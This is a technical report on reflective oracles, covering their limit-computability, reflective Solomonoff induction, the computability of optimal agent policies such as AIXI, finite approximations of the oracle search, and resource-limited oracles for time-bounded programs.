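Raw output probabilities are harder to compute, because a machine that hasn't halted may still halt later. A program with a halting oracle can simulate T for k steps, using its estimates of O's answer probabilities, and so approximate λ(1|x) from below. We can't guarantee more than this for limit-computable oracles in general, because the halting oracle is limit-computable but the halting problem for machines that use it is not.

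Reflective oracles allow a stronger guarantee, derived here. Let D be a machine that runs many copies of T on x in parallel and waits until more than a fraction r of them have output 1. With enough copies, the probability that D stops waiting is above 7/8 if λ(1|x) is slightly above r, and below 1/8 if λ(1|x) is slightly below r. When D stops waiting, it checks the computable guesses at O(D, ε, 1/2) up to that step and outputs the opposite of the answer they indicate. The indicated answer starts at 0, switches to 1 when a guess exceeds 2/3, and switches back to 0 when a guess falls below 1/3, so small changes in the guesses don't flip it repeatedly.

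The guesses converge, so the indicated answer eventually stops changing, and a program with a halting oracle can find a step s after which the answer stays the same. If D had a chance above 1/2 of stopping after step s, it would output the opposite of the final indicated answer with probability above 1/2. O would then have to predict that output with certainty, so the guesses would end up indicating it, which is a contradiction.

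So D stops by step s with probability at least 3/8 if λ(1|x) is slightly above r, and at most 1/8 if it is slightly below. A program with a halting oracle can estimate this probability and tell the two cases apart. By varying r, it can estimate λ(1|x) to any precision, so raw probabilities are limit-computable too.

The two kinds of probability still differ, because a machine that calls O can estimate every completed probability but not every raw one. An ordinary program's raw probability of halting is either 0 or 1, so a machine that could estimate it could decide whether the program halts. No machine can do that with a limit-computable reflective oracle.

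Leike and colleagues described the raw probabilities as lower semicomputable with oracle access. Wyeth and colleagues thought this phrase could be misleading, because calls to O return only random bits. They instead used "O-sampled", which means only that some machine with access to O produces the outputs with those probabilities.

The older phrase can be defended for reflective oracles. A program with access to O can run a binary search on a machine that makes a query and outputs the answer. The search gives intervals that always contain the probability that the answer is 1. The program can use these intervals to compute lower bounds on λ(1|x) that converge to it, although the bounds may differ from run to run.

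Conversely, a machine given rising lower bounds on the probability of each output can sample from those probabilities. Whenever the bound for an output rises, the machine assigns that output an unused part of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals the increase. It also generates a random number bit by bit and returns the output assigned to the part containing that number.

### The gap in ordinary Solomonoff induction

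A universal predictor mixes many hypotheses about how a sequence arises. If a hypothesis μ has weight w, the predictor gives every string at least w times the probability that μ gives it. This property, called dominance, limits how much μ can outperform the predictor. If we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, μ's total lead never exceeds log₂(1/w) bits.

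A predictor that dominates every estimable measure must be less computable than those measures. Suppose its forecasts were estimable. A program could then generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit with forecast probability below 0.6. The predictor would assign the first t bits a probability below 0.6^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. But the sequence is computable, so one of the estimable measures assigns it probability 1, and dominance would keep the predictor's probability above a fixed positive number, which is a contradiction.

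Solomonoff's predictor M mixes all lower semicomputable semimeasures, because no program can list exactly the estimable measures. Leike placed M in the arithmetical hierarchy. The probability M(x) of a string x is lower semicomputable but not estimable. M's forecasts, which are ratios of such probabilities, are in Δ2 but in neither Σ1 nor Π1.

M also loses probability to programs that stop producing output. Mixing only the programs that print infinite sequences would avoid this loss, but Leike showed that the resulting forecasts can be harder to compute. For some choices of universal machine, they are in neither Σ2 nor Π2, so they are not even limit-computable. They are in Δ3, which means that a program with a halting oracle can compute them in the limit.

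As Kusum explains, giving the hypotheses a deterministic oracle A still leaves the best predictor harder to compute than the hypotheses. Its forecasts are limit-computable relative to A, but no program with A computes them. A program with an oracle for the halting problem of machines with A can compute them. But if the hypotheses may use that stronger oracle too, no program with it can compute the best predictor for the larger class.

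### A total universal function

Completion lets us list hypotheses without checking which programs halt. Sam Eisenstat stated this as a fact about universal functions in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017). A universal function f takes a program's number i and an input n and returns program i's output on n.

Turing's universal function f(i, n) is partial because it is undefined when program i never halts on input n. A computable function can't be both total and universal for the programs that always output a bit. If g were such a function, the program that outputs the opposite of g(n, n) on input n would always output a bit, so it would have some number i. On input i, it would have to output both g(i, i) and its opposite.

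Eisenstat showed that, with a reflective oracle, there is a total universal function f whose outputs are random bits. To compute f(i, x), it runs the sampling procedure for the completion of machine i on input x, which halts with probability one. If machine i already halts with probability one on every input, completion leaves its output probabilities unchanged, so f covers every such machine. The program that outputs the opposite of f(n, n) on input n still has some number i, but because the outputs are random, f(i, i) and its opposite only need to have the same distribution, which they do if f(i, i) is a fair coin flip.

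An ordinary randomized program cannot compute such an f, because another program could calculate its output probabilities and do the opposite. It cannot imitate the oracle for the same reason.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

The hypotheses of reflective Solomonoff induction are the completions of all machines that use O. They include every estimable measure, and each hypothesis is estimable with O. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a predictor ξ that belongs to this class and dominates every hypothesis in it.

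If the weights are estimable and add up to one, the construction is easy because the weighted average of the hypotheses is estimable with O. But Solomonoff induction usually gives a hypothesis the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest description. These weights are only lower semicomputable and add up to less than one. Let S(x) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the string x. The natural forecast is S(x1)/S(x), but estimates of this ratio may rise or fall, as they do for M.

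Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a machine Q that refers to its own completion, which they use as ξ. After the string x, Q outputs the bit b with probability S(xb)/ξ(x). Q contains its own description, so it can estimate ξ(x) to any precision by binary search without running itself. It can also approximate S(xb) from below, so it can approximate the ratio from below and sample from it. The probabilities of the two bits may add up to less than one, and O assigns the remaining probability.

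We can prove by induction that ξ(x) is at least S(x) for every string x. This holds for the empty string. If it holds for x, then ξ gives the next bit b a probability of at least S(xb)/ξ(x), because completion never lowers the probability of an output. Multiplying by ξ(x) shows that ξ(xb) is at least S(xb).

The forecasts of ξ and of Solomonoff's M are both limit-computable. Completion removes the difference in computability between the predictor and its hypotheses by adding hypotheses that are as hard to compute as the predictor. It does not make the predictor easier to compute.

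An adversary that calls O cannot defeat ξ. Let A be a machine that queries (Q, x, 1/2) after each string x and outputs the opposite of the answer. Unless the forecast is exactly 1/2, A outputs the bit to which ξ gives the lower probability, and the hypothesis for A gains more than one bit of log score over ξ on that step. That hypothesis has some weight w in ξ, so its expected total lead over ξ is at most log₂(1/w) bits. With probability one, ξ therefore forecasts exactly 1/2 on all but finitely many steps.

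A program with a halting oracle can estimate ξ's forecasts without randomness, so at every step it can choose a bit to which ξ assigns probability below 0.6. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, but ξ doesn't dominate it. So the hypotheses do not include every limit-computable measure.

### Learning part of a pattern

Because ξ is one of its own hypotheses, other hypotheses can use its forecasts. Kusum relies on this to show that ξ learns rules that cover only part of a sequence.

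For example, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. They chose the odd bits using the forecasts of Solomonoff's M. M fails to learn the pattern in this sequence and keeps giving some of the even bits a probability well below one. A normalized version of M, rescaled so that no probability is lost, does learn such patterns.

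With a reflective oracle, a short argument shows that ξ succeeds. Consider the hypothesis that uses ξ's forecasts for the odd bits and predicts with certainty that each even bit repeats the bit before it. It scores the same as ξ on the odd bits and gains on every even bit that ξ did not predict with certainty. Its total lead over ξ is bounded, so ξ's probability for the correct even bit must approach one. This argument does not work for M, because a hypothesis that used M's forecasts might not be among those that M mixes.

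Kusum extends the argument to rules that give computable lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit. If the true source obeys the bounds, the expected sum of squared distances between ξ's forecasts and the permitted intervals is at most (K + C)·ln 2 / 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant that does not depend on them. The source itself does not have to be computable, even with O.

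### Recovering the hypotheses from the forecasts

Every measure that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts is one of the hypotheses. Kusum asks whether the converse can hold, so that a program can compute every hypothesis from the forecasts. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee this, because for any measure that gives every string a positive probability, Kusum constructs a second measure that stays within a factor of two of the first on every string but that no program can compute from the first's forecasts.

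Kusum then constructs a predictor from which every hypothesis can be recovered. Its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on encode a list of all the completed probabilities, for every machine and every input. If the n-th probability on the list is p, the predictor forecasts a 1 after the n-th string with probability (1 + p)/3. A program can recover p by tripling this forecast and subtracting one. After every other string, the predictor agrees with ξ.

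The changes make prediction only slightly worse. No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so at most one forecast changes along any sequence. The changed forecast gives each bit a probability of at least 1/3, so the new predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ does. It therefore still dominates every hypothesis. But to recover a hypothesis, a program may need forecasts for strings that never occur.

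The new predictor is exactly as hard to compute as the oracle O. For each query, one of the hypotheses comes from the machine that makes the query and outputs the answer, so the forecasts contain all of O's answer probabilities. Conversely, a name of O is enough to compute the forecasts. Because reflective oracles are equivalent to consistent guessing, computing some predictor of this kind is exactly as hard as consistent guessing.

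Kusum leaves open whether the original ξ has this property, and whether any predictor that dominates the class and belongs to it lacks the property.

### Why optimal actions are hard to compute

An agent has to choose actions as well as predict. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the history. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted so that the sum is finite. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which predicts its environment with a Solomonoff-style mixture and follows a policy that is optimal for that mixture.

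Leike found upper and lower bounds on how hard several kinds of agent are to compute. In the table, Δ1 means decidable by an ordinary program, and a policy is Π2-hard if it is at least as hard to compute as every Π2 question.

| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that it is in a particular computable environment | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| Knows that it is in a particular lower semicomputable environment | Δ3; Π2-hard for some environments | Δ2; Σ1-hard for some environments |
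| AIXI | Δ3; Σ1-hard for some universal machines | Δ2; Σ1-hard for some universal machines |

The bounds for AIXI, Σ1-hard and Δ3, do not rule out a limit-computable policy. The abstract of Leike's thesis states that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the Π2-hardness proof is for one specially built environment.

Exact optimality is harder than near-optimality because of ties. Precise enough estimates of two actions' values will eventually show which is better if the values differ, but no finite precision can show that they are equal.

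The following example illustrates how Leike's hard environment uses this. The environment shows the agent a program and offers two actions. The second action gives a reward of 1 forever. If the agent takes the first action, the environment runs the program on a random input and gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts. The two actions have equal value exactly when the program halts on every input. An agent that prefers the first action in a tie therefore has to decide a Π2 question that is not limit-computable.

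This proof depends on the tie-breaking rule, since an agent that always takes the second action is optimal and easy to compute. A variant derived here does not depend on that rule. In it, the environment shows the agent a program P that uses a halting oracle and either outputs a bit or runs forever. The statements "P outputs 0" and "P outputs 1" both have the Σ2 form "there exists y such that for all z".

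If the agent takes the first action, the environment picks a random y and gives reward 1 at every step after it finds a z showing that y is not a witness for "P outputs 0". The second action works the same way for "P outputs 1". If P outputs 0, the first action sometimes never earns a reward, so the second is better. If P outputs 1, the first is better. If P runs forever, the two actions are equally good.

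An optimal policy for this environment would therefore solve consistent guessing for programs with a halting oracle. No program with a halting oracle can do that, for the same reason that no ordinary program can solve consistent guessing for ordinary programs. So no optimal policy is limit-computable, however it breaks ties. Randomizing does not help, because a program with a halting oracle could estimate the policy's probabilities and take the more likely action.

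### Comparing two actions with one query

If an environment's probabilities are estimable with O, some optimal policy for it is limit-computable. Leike and colleagues gave the construction for two actions.

Let V(α) and V(β) be the expected discounted rewards from taking each action now and acting optimally afterwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A machine with O can estimate both by looking ahead a fixed number of steps, since discounting limits how much the later rewards can add. It can therefore also sample a bit that is 1 with probability

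(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2.

To choose between actions α and β, the agent uses a machine T that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, where V(α) and V(β) are the values of the two actions. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. For example, if the values are 0.8 and 0.5, the probability is 0.65, so the agent takes α. If α is worse, the probability is below 1/2 and the agent takes β. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are optimal, so the agent doesn't need to detect ties. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best action so far with each remaining one.

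The policy's probability of taking α is the answer probability O(T, x, 1/2), where x is the history, so the policy is limit-computable.

Completion matters here as much as random tie-breaking. In the hard environments above, an action may lead to a search that never ends, so the agent receives no further observations or rewards. O completes such an environment by supplying the missing observations and rewards, which changes the values of the actions. Optimal policies are therefore limit-computable partly because the oracle replaces the hardest environments with easier ones.

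The gain over ordinary AIXI also applies only to exactly optimal policies. Leike showed that for every ε > 0, ordinary AIXI already has a limit-computable policy within ε of optimal.

### Deterministic policies

Every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, but Leike and colleagues remark that a machine with access to O typically cannot compute one. The following example, derived for this report, shows why.

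Consider an environment that gives the agent a randomly chosen machine, and the agent guesses its output. The environment then samples a bit from the machine's completion and rewards the agent if the guess was right. Suppose some machine with access to O always made the same optimal guess when given the same machine. We could then build a new machine that runs this policy on its own description and outputs the opposite of the guess. This new machine would output the same bit on every run, so the policy's guess would always be wrong and could not be optimal.

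Deterministic optimal policies are still limit-computable. A program with a halting oracle can estimate O(T, x, 1/2) to within 1/3 and take α if the estimate is above 1/2 and β otherwise. If one action is better, O(T, x, 1/2) is 0 or 1 and the program chooses correctly, and if the actions tie, either choice is optimal. Rounding works because this program is not one of the machines that O has to predict.

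### Policies that are optimal against each other

The same method works when several agents share an environment and each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. Each agent's machine contains descriptions of all the machines, including its own. It works out what the other agents will do by querying O instead of running their machines, then picks its best action with the comparison above, and every step halts with probability one.

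Leike and colleagues concluded that every computable environment with several agents has limit-computable policies that are each optimal given the others. These policies depend on the environment, so the agents have to know it.

Wyeth and colleagues also show that agents can approach best responses to each other without knowing the environment. For any given number of agents, a single set of limit-computable policies achieves this in every computable environment. For every ε above zero, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches one over time.

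These policies use Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows an optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The belief weights must be estimable and add up to one. With weights like 2^−K, which add up to less than one, the agent may never finish picking an environment. Wyeth and colleagues point out that completing each weight separately might not solve this, because the completed weights might not add up to one.

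## What a finite approximation can guarantee

Leike and colleagues write in their abstract that their results "can be computationally approximated arbitrarily closely", and Wyeth and colleagues make nearly the same claim. The claim is correct, because the search for a reflective oracle gets as close to its limit as we like if it runs long enough. But we have to stop the search, and then we have only a finite chain of tables. We might want to know whether the last table is wrong, how deep the search must go before its answers are close to the limit, or how often those answers can still change. We might also hope to remove the uncertainty by accepting rougher answers.

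### Ruling tables out

If a table fails the finite test, we can discard it for good, since it is not the rounded version of any reflective oracle. We call a table live if it has an infinite chain of passing tables above it and dead if it doesn't. A program can eventually discard every dead table, even one that passes the test, by exploring the passing chains above it level by level. If none of these chains is infinite, they all run out by some level.

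Passing the test, however often, does not show that a table is live. Let M be an ordinary program that outputs 1 after N steps, and consider the query about M at the threshold 1/2. From level N on, the test requires this query's entry to be 1. An entry below 1 never reaches 1 at a later level, because the permitted changes are too small. So a table whose entry for this query is 0 is dead from the start, but M's output doesn't appear in the simulation until level N.

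The mistake need not make the table's other entries fail the test any earlier. Suppose we fix all answers about M at 0. Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem for arbitrary sets of queries implies that some oracle gives these answers and meets the reflection conditions on all queries about other machines. Its rounded versions pass the test at every level below N, because M has produced no output by then and the test doesn't constrain the entries about M. The program that looks for a counterexample to Pólya's conjecture stops only when it reaches 906,150,257. If it then outputs 1, a table with the wrong answer about it can pass the test at more than 900 million levels.

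No program can even name one live table for each level, because the entries about ordinary programs would then give a computable consistent guesser.

A program can still certify some individual answers. At each level m, it can list the entry for a given query from every table that ends a passing chain. Every reflective oracle's answer probability for that query is within 2^−m of a listed entry. If all reflective oracles give the query the same probability, then by compactness the entries converge to it, and the program can bound its error at every level. The entries converge to 1/2 for the liar machine's query, but for the machine H, which outputs the answer to a query about itself, both 0 and 1 stay on the list at every level.

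The search therefore eventually answers correctly any query on which all reflective oracles agree, but no program can tell in advance which queries these are. When a query asks about an ordinary program at the threshold 1/2, all reflective oracles agree if the program outputs a bit and can disagree if it runs forever, so identifying the queries on which they agree would solve the halting problem.

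### How deep the search has to go

We can't recognize a live table, but a long enough passing chain must contain one. Each of the finitely many dead tables at level n has passing chains above it only up to some finite level. Let K(n) be the first level above n that none of these chains reaches. Any passing chain that reaches level K(n) must have a live table at level n, so its answers to the first n queries are within 2^−n of the answers of some reflective oracle.

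In the earlier example, where the liar machine took five steps to finish, K(2) is 5. The entries 0 and 1 at level 2 are both dead, but the chains above them pass the test until level 5.

When the search's chain first reaches level K(n), the table at level n and all the tables before it in the chain are live. The search leaves a table only after exhausting the passing chains above it, so it never leaves a live one, and these tables are final. The entries at level n are then within 2^−n of the oracle to which the search converges, not just of some reflective oracle.

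No computable function bounds K(n) from above. If one did, an ordinary program could run the search until its chain reached the level given by that bound, then read off the table at level n. The program could then estimate the answers of a reflective oracle to any precision, which is impossible.

Suppose the first n queries include the one about M at the threshold 1/2, and M outputs a bit after N steps. A table with the wrong answer about M can pass at every level below N, so K(n) is at least N. K(n) is therefore at least the longest running time among all the programs of this kind that the first n queries cover.

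K(n) also has an upper bound, though not a computable one. A table at level n has n entries with 2^n + 1 possible values each, so we can describe it in about n² bits. If the table is dead, a program that contains this description and explores the chains above it eventually halts. K(n) is therefore at most B(m) for some m not much larger than n², where B(m) is the longest running time of any halting program of m bits or fewer.

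No procedure that converges to a reflective oracle can have a computable bound on its waiting time, so a more efficient search would not solve the problem.

### Counting the changes

We can compute a bound on how often the answers change, but not on when they stop. To count changes, we have to fix the precision. If we always read an answer from the last table in the chain, it may keep changing forever by smaller and smaller amounts. For example, the liar machine's entry goes from 15/32 to 31/64 and on towards 1/2. So we read the first k answers from the table at level k. While the search is backtracking and has no table at that level, we keep the last table it had there.

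If the program records the tables it has ruled out, each table can appear only once at level k. There are (2^k + 1)^k possible tables at that level, so the first k answers change fewer than (2^k + 1)^k times. This bound, derived here, is 25 for k = 2, 729 for k = 3 and about 1.3 × 10^30 for k = 10.

Without the record, the same table may recur in a different chain, so we have to count chains instead of tables. The number of chains is still finite and computable at every level, with 35 reaching level 2 and 2,223 reaching level 3. The bound also grows with the number of output symbols. Wyeth and colleagues' tables have a separate entry for each symbol, so with three symbols there are 5^6 = 15,625 possible tables at level 2.

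The actual number of changes may be much smaller. In the liar machine example at level 4, a search that starts with the smallest values goes through the entries 0, 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 7/16, which is seven changes on a grid of 17 values.

If we knew exactly how many changes there would be, we could wait for the last one and stop. But no program can compute this number for every k, because that would make the oracle estimable. Supplying the number as a hint may also save no space, since for k = 10 it may take 101 bits to write down, which is enough for the table of ten answers itself.

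The oracle that the search finds is one of the simpler limit-computable objects by Nies's measure, which counts changes. But a bound on the number of changes does not limit the time between them. A level 2 table can change at most 24 times, yet it may stay the same for a billion steps and then change.

### Accepting rougher answers

A reflective oracle has to be right even when a machine's probability of outputting 1 is extremely close to the threshold. It seems plausible that this requirement makes the oracle uncomputable, and that an oracle with some margin for error would be easier to compute.

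To test this, we define an ε-reflective oracle, where ε is now a margin of error rather than the empty string. It has to meet two conditions for every query (T, x, p):

1. If λ(1|x) > p + ε, then O(T, x, p) = 1.
2. If λ(0|x) > 1 − p + ε, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

When ε = 0, these are the original conditions. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a machine always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.65. The oracle must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.55 and 0 at thresholds above 0.75, and may give any answer at thresholds in between. It may also answer 1 to the liar machine's query with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, instead of exactly 0.5.

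Every reflective oracle is also ε-reflective, so ε-reflective oracles exist. But for any ε below 1/2, none of them is estimable. The proof, derived here, uses the machine C from the earlier impossibility proof. C estimates the oracle's answer to the query about C itself at the threshold 1/2, then outputs the opposite. Because C outputs the same bit on every run, its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, which differs from the threshold by 1/2, more than ε. The oracle must therefore predict C's output with certainty, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

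At ε = 1/2, a computable oracle can meet both conditions without looking at the machine. It answers 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This works because the first condition can apply only if p is below 1/2, and the second only if p is above 1/2. For every ε, either no computable oracle exists or one that ignores the machine is good enough.

We could also require the oracle to give the right answer only with probability at least 1 − δ when one of the conditions applies, for some δ below 1/2. If δ is 0.4, the oracle answers the query about C with 1 at least 60% of the time if C outputs 1, and at most 40% of the time if C outputs 0. C can tell these cases apart by estimating the answer probability to within 0.05 instead of 1/3, and it again does the opposite. In general, an estimate with an error below 1/2 − δ is enough. At δ = 1/2, the problem becomes trivial again, because the oracle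 can answer every query with a fair coin flip.

Ordinary programs that flip coins can't supply such answers either, for the same reason that they can't imitate a reflective oracle exactly.

Computing some oracle with margins ε and δ below 1/2 is exactly as hard as computing some reflective oracle without them, so allowing rougher answers does not reduce the computing power required. If an ordinary program without coin flips outputs a bit, it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, so an oracle with these margins must still favour the right answer at the threshold 1/2. Any name of the oracle therefore gives a consistent guesser, which is enough to compute an exactly reflective oracle.

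### Restricting the machines instead

Exact answers become computable if we restrict the machines the oracle must cover. Fallenstein and colleagues built finite games from limited sets of queries, and any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can be used to compute the oracle's answers in these games. If there are n queries and each machine makes at most B calls, the game has n(2B + 1) players.

For the liar machine's query, this gives a game with three players. The first player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. The second player provides the answer that the liar machine receives. The third plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the second, whose payoffs make the second player choose 1 with the same probability as the first in equilibrium. Choosing 1 gives the first player a payoff equal to the probability that the liar machine outputs 1,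 and choosing 0 gives a payoff equal to the query's threshold, 1/2.

If the second player chose 1 more than half the time, the liar machine would usually output 0, and the first player would do better by always choosing 0. The second player would then have to choose 0 as well, which contradicts the assumption. A similar contradiction rules out choosing 1 less than half the time. The first two players must therefore each choose 1 with probability 1/2, which is the exact answer a reflective oracle gives.

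The machine C cannot defeat this method, because the method covers only machines that always halt, and C would never halt if it used the method to predict the answer about itself. To set up the game, the method has to work out what each machine outputs for every possible sequence of oracle answers. It would therefore have to run C, which would start the method again, and so on forever.

So an ordinary program can find exact answers for a suitable finite set of machines, but it can't give even rough answers for all machines. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* restricts the class of machines in a different way, by limiting their running time.

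At every finite stage of the search, a table that passes the test comes with a guarantee for a restricted class of machines. Suppose a table at level k passes, and we use its entries as an oracle's answer probabilities. Suppose also that a machine T, on input x, always finishes within k steps, makes at most c oracle calls and queries only within the table. The test's simulation of T differs from a real run only in its safety margin, which ends the simulated run with probability at most 2 · 2^−k at each call. The simulated probability of each output is therefore at most 2c · 2^−k below the real one.

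The table's entries for T on input x therefore meet the conditions for an ε-reflective oracle with ε = 2c · 2^−k. If the real probability of outputting 1 exceeds p by more than ε, the simulated probability also exceeds p, so the test requires the entry to be 1. The same argument works for 0. At level 20, for a machine that makes three calls, ε is about 0.000006.

A program can find such a table for any k by trying every table at that level, since the rounded version of a reflective oracle always passes the test. The table it finds may be dead, and its answers about longer-running machines may all be wrong. The guarantee for the short-running machines still holds, because it depends only on the test at level k.

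## Oracles for programs with bounded running time

Turning queries into a game gives exact answers about some finite sets of programs. If the programs always finish within a known time, we can also find these answers directly by solving polynomial equations.

Suppose we have n queries about programs that always output a bit within t steps and make no queries except these n. Let a_i be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the i-th query. Each run of a program involves at most t coin flips and oracle answers, so its probability is a product of at most t factors, each of the form 1/2, a_i or 1 − a_i. Adding the probabilities of the runs that output 1 gives the program's probability of outputting 1, which is a polynomial in a_1, …, a_n. We write P_i for this polynomial for the program in the i-th query, and p_i for the threshold in that query.

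The time limit ensures that a finite list of queries is enough. A program that halts only with probability one could use coin flips to pick a query from an infinite list.

The reflection conditions require a_i to be 1 if P_i is above p_i and 0 if P_i is below p_i. Because the list is finite, the finite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem is enough to prove that some list of answers meets these conditions.

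A program can find such a list by going through the 3^n ways the P_i could each be above, below or equal to their thresholds. Each way gives a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, if P_i is above p_i, the system includes P_i > p_i and a_i = 1. Alfred Tarski showed that a program can decide whether such a system has a solution in the real numbers, and if it does, the program can compute one to any precision. At least one of the systems must have a solution.

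The solutions may be irrational. Let J be a machine that makes the query (J, ε, 1/2) twice and outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, then J outputs 1 with probability 1 − a². As with the liar machine, this probability must equal 1/2, so a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

### Two machines that query each other

Two machines playing Matching Pennies give a small example. Machine A asks the oracle whether B outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and returns the answer, while B asks the same about A and returns the opposite. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query about A, and b the probability that it answers 1 to the query about B. Then A outputs 1 with probability b, and B outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. Each row of the table covers three of the nine systems to try.

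| A's probability of outputting 1 | Required answer about A | B's probability of outputting 1 | Required answer about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| b above 1/2 | a = 1 | 0 | b = 0, a contradiction |
| b below 1/2 | a = 0 | 1 | b = 1, a contradiction |
| b = 1/2 | any a | 1 − a | b = 1/2 is allowed only if 1 − a = 1/2 |

Only the system in which both probabilities equal their thresholds has a solution, so each machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

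With other thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, the same reasoning shows that each machine outputs 1 with probability equal to the threshold in the other machine's query. For example, if B's query tests whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/3, then A outputs 1 with probability 1/3.

### The cost of finding the answers

Trying all 3^n systems takes exponential time. If approximate answers are enough, we could try every point on a fine grid instead, but the number of points is also exponential in n.

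Finding consistent answers is at least as hard as finding Nash equilibria, because we can write each player of a game as a program that uses the oracle to choose the better of two actions. A commenter on *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, a forum post about games between agents with limited computing power, expected that reaching an equilibrium would take computing resources exponential in the size of the game. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, cited in the reply, finds approximate equilibria faster, taking about m^(log m) steps for two players with m actions each and any fixed error.

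That algorithm doesn't help much here, because its running time is exponential in the number of players, and the games that come from oracle queries have many players with two actions each. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2015 that finding an approximate equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete for some fixed error, even if each player's payoff depends on only three others. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the PPAD-complete ones. The programs for these games are short, so finding oracle answers for them is also PPAD-hard, even if the oracle only has to be ε-reflective for a small fixed ε.

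### How a chain of calls escapes a time limit

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* is an attempt to cover every program that runs fast enough, rather than a finite list that has to be chosen in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed it among new research in a 2018 newsletter.

The obvious approach is to add a number n to each query and require correct answers about every program that runs in time polynomial in n. The post shows that this doesn't limit the oracle's power. Take any ordinary program M that eventually outputs a bit, however long it takes, and let E be the following program:

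1. On input n, E runs M for n steps. If M outputs a bit in that time, E outputs the same bit.
2. Otherwise, E asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 on input 2^n, and returns the answer.

Running M for n steps takes time proportional to about n log n, and writing down 2^n takes time proportional to n. E therefore runs in polynomial time for every n, so the oracle has to be right about its output. Each call raises the limit from n to 2^n. If we start with n = 10, the second limit is 1,024 and the third has 309 digits. After enough calls, the limit exceeds M's running time. The last program in the chain then outputs M's bit, the oracle has to predict this correctly, and the answer passes back through the chain to the first program.

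If M runs forever, the chain never ends, and the oracle may give either answer as long as the answers along the chain are consistent. The answers about E for every possible M therefore form a consistent guesser. Such an oracle is uncomputable, even though every program it covers runs in polynomial time.

In the post's solution, a program that runs with the number n can only make queries with numbers up to n, so the number never increases along a chain of calls. For a given increasing function f, such as a polynomial, every program in the chain then has a running time and query length of at most f(n). If a program exceeds these limits, the oracle may answer anything about it. There are only finitely many queries of length f(n) or less, so the oracle is computable.

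### Memory and nondeterminism

The post gives two theorems about the problems that a program can solve in time f(n) with an oracle for the limit f(n).

- There is a constant c such that, for any function f, a program with time limit c·f and an oracle for that limit can solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve using f units of memory.
- There is a constant c such that, for any function f that a program can compute in time proportional to f, a program with time limit c·f and an oracle for that limit can solve every problem that a nondeterministic program can solve in time f.

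The proof of the first theorem uses the oracle to divide a long computation among many short programs. Each program carries out a fixed number of steps of the original computation and writes the resulting memory state into a query about the next program. The state takes up at most about f symbols, so each program stays within its limit even if the whole computation takes exponentially many steps.

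A nondeterministic program makes a series of choices, and its answer is yes if some series leads it to accept. In the proof of the second theorem, a randomized program makes these choices by flipping coins. If any series leads to acceptance, the probability that the program accepts is at least some exponentially small bound. A single query with a threshold below this bound shows whether the program ever accepts.

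*Bounded Oracle Induction*, a later post, uses the same trick to test whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be true. A program assigns random values to the variables and outputs 1 if they make the formula true. If some assignment works, the program outputs 1 with probability at least 2^−n, so the query uses the threshold 2^−(n+1). A threshold of zero would not work, because the program's probability of outputting 1 would equal the threshold when the formula is never true, and the oracle could then answer at random.

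According to the first post, its theorems took about two hours' work, and more could probably be proved easily. One commenter found the proof of the first theorem unclear and thought the existence proof was not rigorous, though it would probably work. The same commenter asked for an upper bound on what the oracle makes possible, and another asked for clear formal statements. *Bounded Oracle Induction* restates the definition more clearly, and we can fill the other gaps as follows.

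To prove that the oracle exists for a time limit t, we consider the finitely many queries that a program can write down within t steps. We treat any program that hasn't produced a bit after t steps as outputting 0. This gives a finite system of the kind described above, so consistent answers exist. The cutoff doesn't affect programs that output a bit within t steps, so the answers about them are correct.

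The first theorem is easier to understand working backwards from the end of the computation. The last program in the chain makes no oracle calls, so the oracle must predict its output with certainty. The program before it therefore receives the right answer and returns it, so the oracle must predict that program's output with certainty too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier program, back to the first.

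### Exponential time

The same backwards reasoning gives a stronger result, derived here. If f is at least the length of the input, a program with an oracle for a time limit proportional to f can solve any problem that an ordinary program can solve in 2^f steps.

We represent the run of M as a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. The content of a cell, including whether M is working there and in what internal state, depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. For each cell in the grid, we write a short program that computes one bit of its content. The program queries the oracle about the three cells in the previous row and applies M's rules. Programs for the first row read the content from the input instead.

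Row and column numbers have about f digits, so each of these programs takes time proportional to f. The programs for the first row make no calls, so the oracle must be right about them, and therefore about the second row and every later row. One query about the last row gives M's answer.

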